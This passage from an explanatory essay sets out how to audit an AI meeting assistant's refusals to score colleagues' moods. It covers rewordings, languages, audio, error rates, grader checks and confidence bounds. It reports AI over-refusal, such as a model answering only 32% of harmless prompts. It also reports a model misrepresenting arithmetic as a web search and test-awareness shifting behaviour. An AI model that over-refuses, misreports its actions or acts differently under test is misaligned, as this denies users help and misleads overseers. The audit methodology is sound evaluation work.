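The auditor also needs to test several wordings of each request. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) notes that tests of over-refusal mainly score each prompt separately, so they can't show whether a small rewording with the same meaning turns an answer into a refusal. Users do reword requests, and Microsoft's guide for its own staff advises them to reframe prompts that Copilot blocks, though its examples concern copyright and impersonation. A colleague who is refused an answer about how annoyed Martin was may next ask what his energy was like, so the auditor should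 follow each refusal with a reworded request.

The auditor should then translate the requests into other languages. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measured over-refusal in English and five other languages, using 100 prompts from each of three tests in every language. All of those prompts were harmless, so an auditor would have to add forbidden ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute has published a test, in five languages and in both text and speech, of whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask. This shows that testing across languages and media together is practical.

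With sound or video, the auditor can test whether the assistant infers feelings from a person's voice, which a transcript doesn't allow. The actor playing Martin can say "fine, let's just do that" cheerfully in one recording and through gritted teeth in another, and the auditor can ask for a summary of each. If the assistant writes "Martin agreed" for the first and "Martin reluctantly agreed" for the second, it is inferring a feeling from his voice. Because replies vary between runs anyway, the auditor should repeat the request perhaps 20 times per recording and compare how often words like "reluctantly" appear.

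The auditor should also check that the assistant still answers permitted questions about the video, such as a blind colleague's "Did Martin frown?" *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) reports that safety training can make models that accept images refuse harmless requests more often.

Long conversations need their own tests because a user can assemble a profile from small questions. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) has one set of 580 single prompts and another of multi-turn conversations. In a meeting version, the user could ask about ten of Martin's remarks and then say, "So overall, was he on board?" The grader should read the whole conversation, since ten acceptable replies may be followed by one that combines them into an overall judgment.

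Finally, some tests should contain no forbidden request. If the auditor types only "Summarise the call" and the assistant writes that Martin "seemed checked out", everyone who reads the minutes will see a judgement nobody asked for. Even a low failure rate matters because a summary mentions many people. If the assistant attributes an unsupported feeling to 0.5% of the people it mentions, and its mistakes are independent, about 3.4% of summaries covering seven people will contain at least one (1 − 0.995⁷).

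Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. A hundred pairs in four wordings, five languages and three formats would make 12,000 requests before any repeats. Software can send that many, but people have to check some of the replies, so it is more sensible to test a random sample of the combinations.

### Two error rates

The auditor should report two figures:

missed-refusal rate = forbidden requests that got a forbidden answer / all forbidden requests

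over-refusal rate = allowed requests that the assistant declined / all allowed requests

An audit needs separate figures for harmful and harmless prompts, as the results of two models on XSTest show. XSTest is the set of 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts that includes the Python question. The model in *Safe Transformer* (2026) has an internal switch that controls whether it refuses. With the switch on automatic, it refused 99.5% of the harmful prompts but answered only 32% of the harmless ones. The model in *PsychoSafe* (2026), which was trained to refuse in a psychologically informed way, refused just 3.6% of the harmless prompts but only 17% of the harmful ones, down from 59% before that training.

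The first model responded correctly in 279 of 450 cases (62%) and the second in 275 (61%). Their overall accuracy is almost the same, but one would frustrate nearly everyone who asked an ordinary question about a colleague, while the other would give most of the scores requested.

Whether a partial answer counts as an over-refusal depends on the request. Speaking times and an explanation are the right response when somebody asks who was disengaged, but giving only speaking times is an over-refusal when they ask what objections people raised. The auditor should also separately count bare refusals, such as "I can't help with that", which follow the rule but give the asker nothing.

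### Grading thousands of replies

Another model will have to grade most of the replies, and simple grading methods miss the important failures. One measure in *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if its opening resembles a standard refusal, whatever comes next. If an assistant declined to rate Martin and then called him defensive, that method would still count the reply as a refusal.

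People need to check the grader, including the replies it passed. When AISI built an automated monitor to catch models cheating in its tests, it compared the monitor's verdicts with examples of cheating that staff had identified by hand. This showed roughly how much the monitor missed, and AISI treated the monitor's results as lower bounds on cheating. For a meeting assistant, two people could grade the same sample of replies separately and then discuss any disagreements. They are likely to disagree over phrases such as "Martin pushed back", which one reader may take as a description and another as a comment on his attitude.

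Overall agreement with people is a poor measure of a grader when failures are rare. If 1% of replies break the rule, a grader that passes every reply will agree with people 99% of the time.

False alarms matter too. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 replies break the rule, and that the grader catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the acceptable replies. It will flag 90 real failures and 99 false ones, which makes the failure rate look like 1.9%. If people have measured both of the grader's error rates, the auditor can correct for them:

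true failure rate = (share flagged − f) / (c − f)

Here c is the share of real failures that the grader catches, and f is the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. In the example, (0.0189 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) gives 0.01, the true failure rate. The correction adjusts the overall rate but can't identify which flags are mistaken, so someone should still read every flagged reply before accusing a provider.

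### What 300 clean results prove

Suppose the auditor sends 300 independent forbidden requests and the assistant refuses them all. An assistant that failed 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing this, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. So the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n tests without a failure, the upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

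The last column of the table assumes that users make 100,000 forbidden requests a day.

| Tests, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate | Forbidden scores a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

If users ask 100,000 questions a day and 5% of them request forbidden scores, the 300-test result is still consistent with up to about 50 forbidden scores a day. One failure in the 300 tests would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%.

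The true rate may be far below this upper limit. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses (K + ½) / (N + 1) to estimate rates, where K is the number of failures and N the number of replies, so that they can be compared even when a count is zero. For no failures in 300 replies, that gives 0.17%. This estimate is useful for comparing two versions of an assistant, but it shouldn't replace the upper limit in a published audit.

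Near-duplicate prompts weaken the result because they tend to pass or fail together. If the 300 tests are really 30 requests with ten wordings each, they are worth

300 / (1 + (10 − 1) × ρ)

independent tests, where ρ is the correlation between the results for two wordings of the same request. At a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 55, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 5%. If all ten wordings always get the same result, the auditor has only 30 independent tests and a limit of about 10%. New situations therefore add more to an audit than extra wordings do, though the wordings are still needed to find weak spots.

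These limits apply to the mix of requests in the test. The test may produce more failures than ordinary users would see if the auditor picked hard cases, or fewer if the cases were easy.

### Equal treatment

The auditor tests whether the assistant treats people alike by changing one detail about the person scored or the asker, such as a name or job title, and keeping everything else the same. Office 365 for IT Pros ran a small version of this test on Copilot's old setting by sending the same question both as a restricted user and as an unrestricted one.

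The useful results are the pairs where the two replies differ. Suppose the auditor asks 300 forbidden questions about Martin and the same 300 about Agnieszka. In 12 pairs, the assistant rates only one of them, and in ten of those 12 it rates Agnieszka. If names made no difference, each of the 12 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time. That is a reason for concern, although an auditor who compares 25 such details should expect about one result like this by chance. The auditor can check by repeating the comparison with new questions.

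Failure rates are especially hard to establish for small groups. If an assistant passes all of a hundred tests in Polish, its failure rate in Polish could still be 3%, even if it did well on thousands of tests in English.

### Results that go out of date

An audit describes one version of a product. A February 2026 audit of Copilot's answers about mood would have been out of date within weeks, because Microsoft extended its block to all users in March, as Office 365 for IT Pros reported. Microsoft warns its own staff that "what works today may not fly tomorrow" with Copilot's guidelines.

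The auditor should record the date, the model, the employer's settings and any filters, then repeat part of the test after each update. The auditor should also keep some of the questions secret, or the provider could train the assistant on them and get a good result that doesn't carry over to other questions.

An assistant's behavior in a test may also depend on what it is told the test is for. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that telling an AI agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its results, but telling it the right or wrong purpose of the test changed them substantially.

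### Learning from real chats

Real chats would show what users ask, but reading them would expose the people the rule protects. The auditor would see Martin's words along with his colleagues' theories about what he meant.

OpenAI has a method that reduces the exposure. Software strips identifying details from past conversations and removes the old model's last reply. The new model writes a replacement, a grader labels it, and the researchers publish only totals. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, looking for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real chats and almost all traditional tests.

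Some predictions were badly wrong. Williams and colleagues expected GPT-5.4 to present a browser tool's arithmetic as a web search in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases, but it did so in 35.2. OpenAI also warns that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000. That limit wouldn't matter in a meeting product where 5% of questions were forbidden and 1% of those got a score, because failures would make up one message in 2,000. In a general chatbot where only one message in 10,000 asked for a colleague's score, the same 1% failure rate would produce one failure per million messages, which is too rare for this method to measure.

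The study also left out ChatGPT Enterprise and any conversation with a file attached, which probably contain many of the meeting transcripts. OpenAI used chats only from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. The person typing gave that permission, and it is hard to see how it could cover Martin. Removing his name wouldn't protect him much either, because a colleague on the audit team might recognize him from a description of an engineer whose supplier had let him down just before the deadline call.

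A more private option is to run the grader inside the employer's own system and send the auditor only the totals. Adding a small random number to each total, as in differential privacy, makes it harder to work out whether any one conversation is included. If that number is nearly always between −3 and 3, it hardly affects a company's total of 450 refusals but makes a four-person team's total of two too unreliable to interpret, which is what Martin would want. Protecting someone who appears in dozens of conversations requires larger random numbers.

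Totals can't reveal a new kind of failure, though, and outsiders can't check whether the grader was right. Totals work best as a warning. If refusals suddenly fall after an update, the auditor can use invented meetings to look for the cause.

### Who could do it

The provider is best placed to test the refusals, because it can try each version before release and see whether a failure comes from the model or a filter. But it also has the most to lose from publishing a bad result.

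An employer can test the settings its staff use, in the languages they speak. Some employers already publish long assessments of these products. *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), a data protection assessment of Copilot by the Danish state agencies Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It, runs to 245 pages. The agencies issued their second version less than three months after the first, which suggests that such assessments need frequent updates.

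Works councils have the clearest reason to care about Martin, since they represent the people being scored. Microsoft says its own councils let staff use Copilot under restrictions while the councils reviewed it and considered whether to block features. A council could ask for both error rates before lifting such restrictions. It may need outside help to interpret them, and it can't represent a client who joins the call from another company.

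Data protection authorities can inspect a company without its agreement, as the Italian authority did with Myndoor. Market surveillance authorities, which enforce the AI Act's product rules, clearly have a role when software infers emotions from faces or voices. They have less reason to test whether an assistant refuses to score people from a transcript while the Commission considers such scoring outside the ban.

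Outside evaluators can be more independent than the provider, but they depend on access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes a plan for the research organisation's staff to spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without properly doing the task). The list doesn't include scoring colleagues, but the same arrangement would suit it. An evaluator without such access can still buy the product and send it questions, or replay public chats. OpenAI tried replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data.

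### The Dutch assessment of Copilot

The closest published audit is Privacy Company's examination of Microsoft 365 Copilot as a whole, carried out for SURF. PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* describes the 217-page assessment of the paid education version. The testers used Copilot on several platforms, intercepted its network traffic and found that it reported 208 types of usage event. They also asked it questions and checked the answers. In one case it suggested five scientific papers with different titles but the same source reference.

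Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) lists two medium and nine low risks. One of the medium risks is inaccurate personal data in Copilot's replies, rated medium partly because the Workplace Harm filter couldn't be disabled or adjusted. Microsoft had published four sentences about the filter's purpose. They don't show which requests the filter is meant to allow, so an auditor can't write good contrast pairs from them. In *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026), a Microsoft manager reports that a reassessment in May left the recommendation unchanged, with accuracy still a medium risk.

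These summaries give neither a missed-refusal rate nor an over-refusal rate for the filter, so they can't show how well it protects people. SURF asked institutions to pass on complaints about incorrect filtering, which should bring in reports of over-refusals, because the people refused see the refusal and may be annoyed enough to report it. It will bring in far fewer reports of missed refusals, because the asker got the score she wanted and Martin never saw it.
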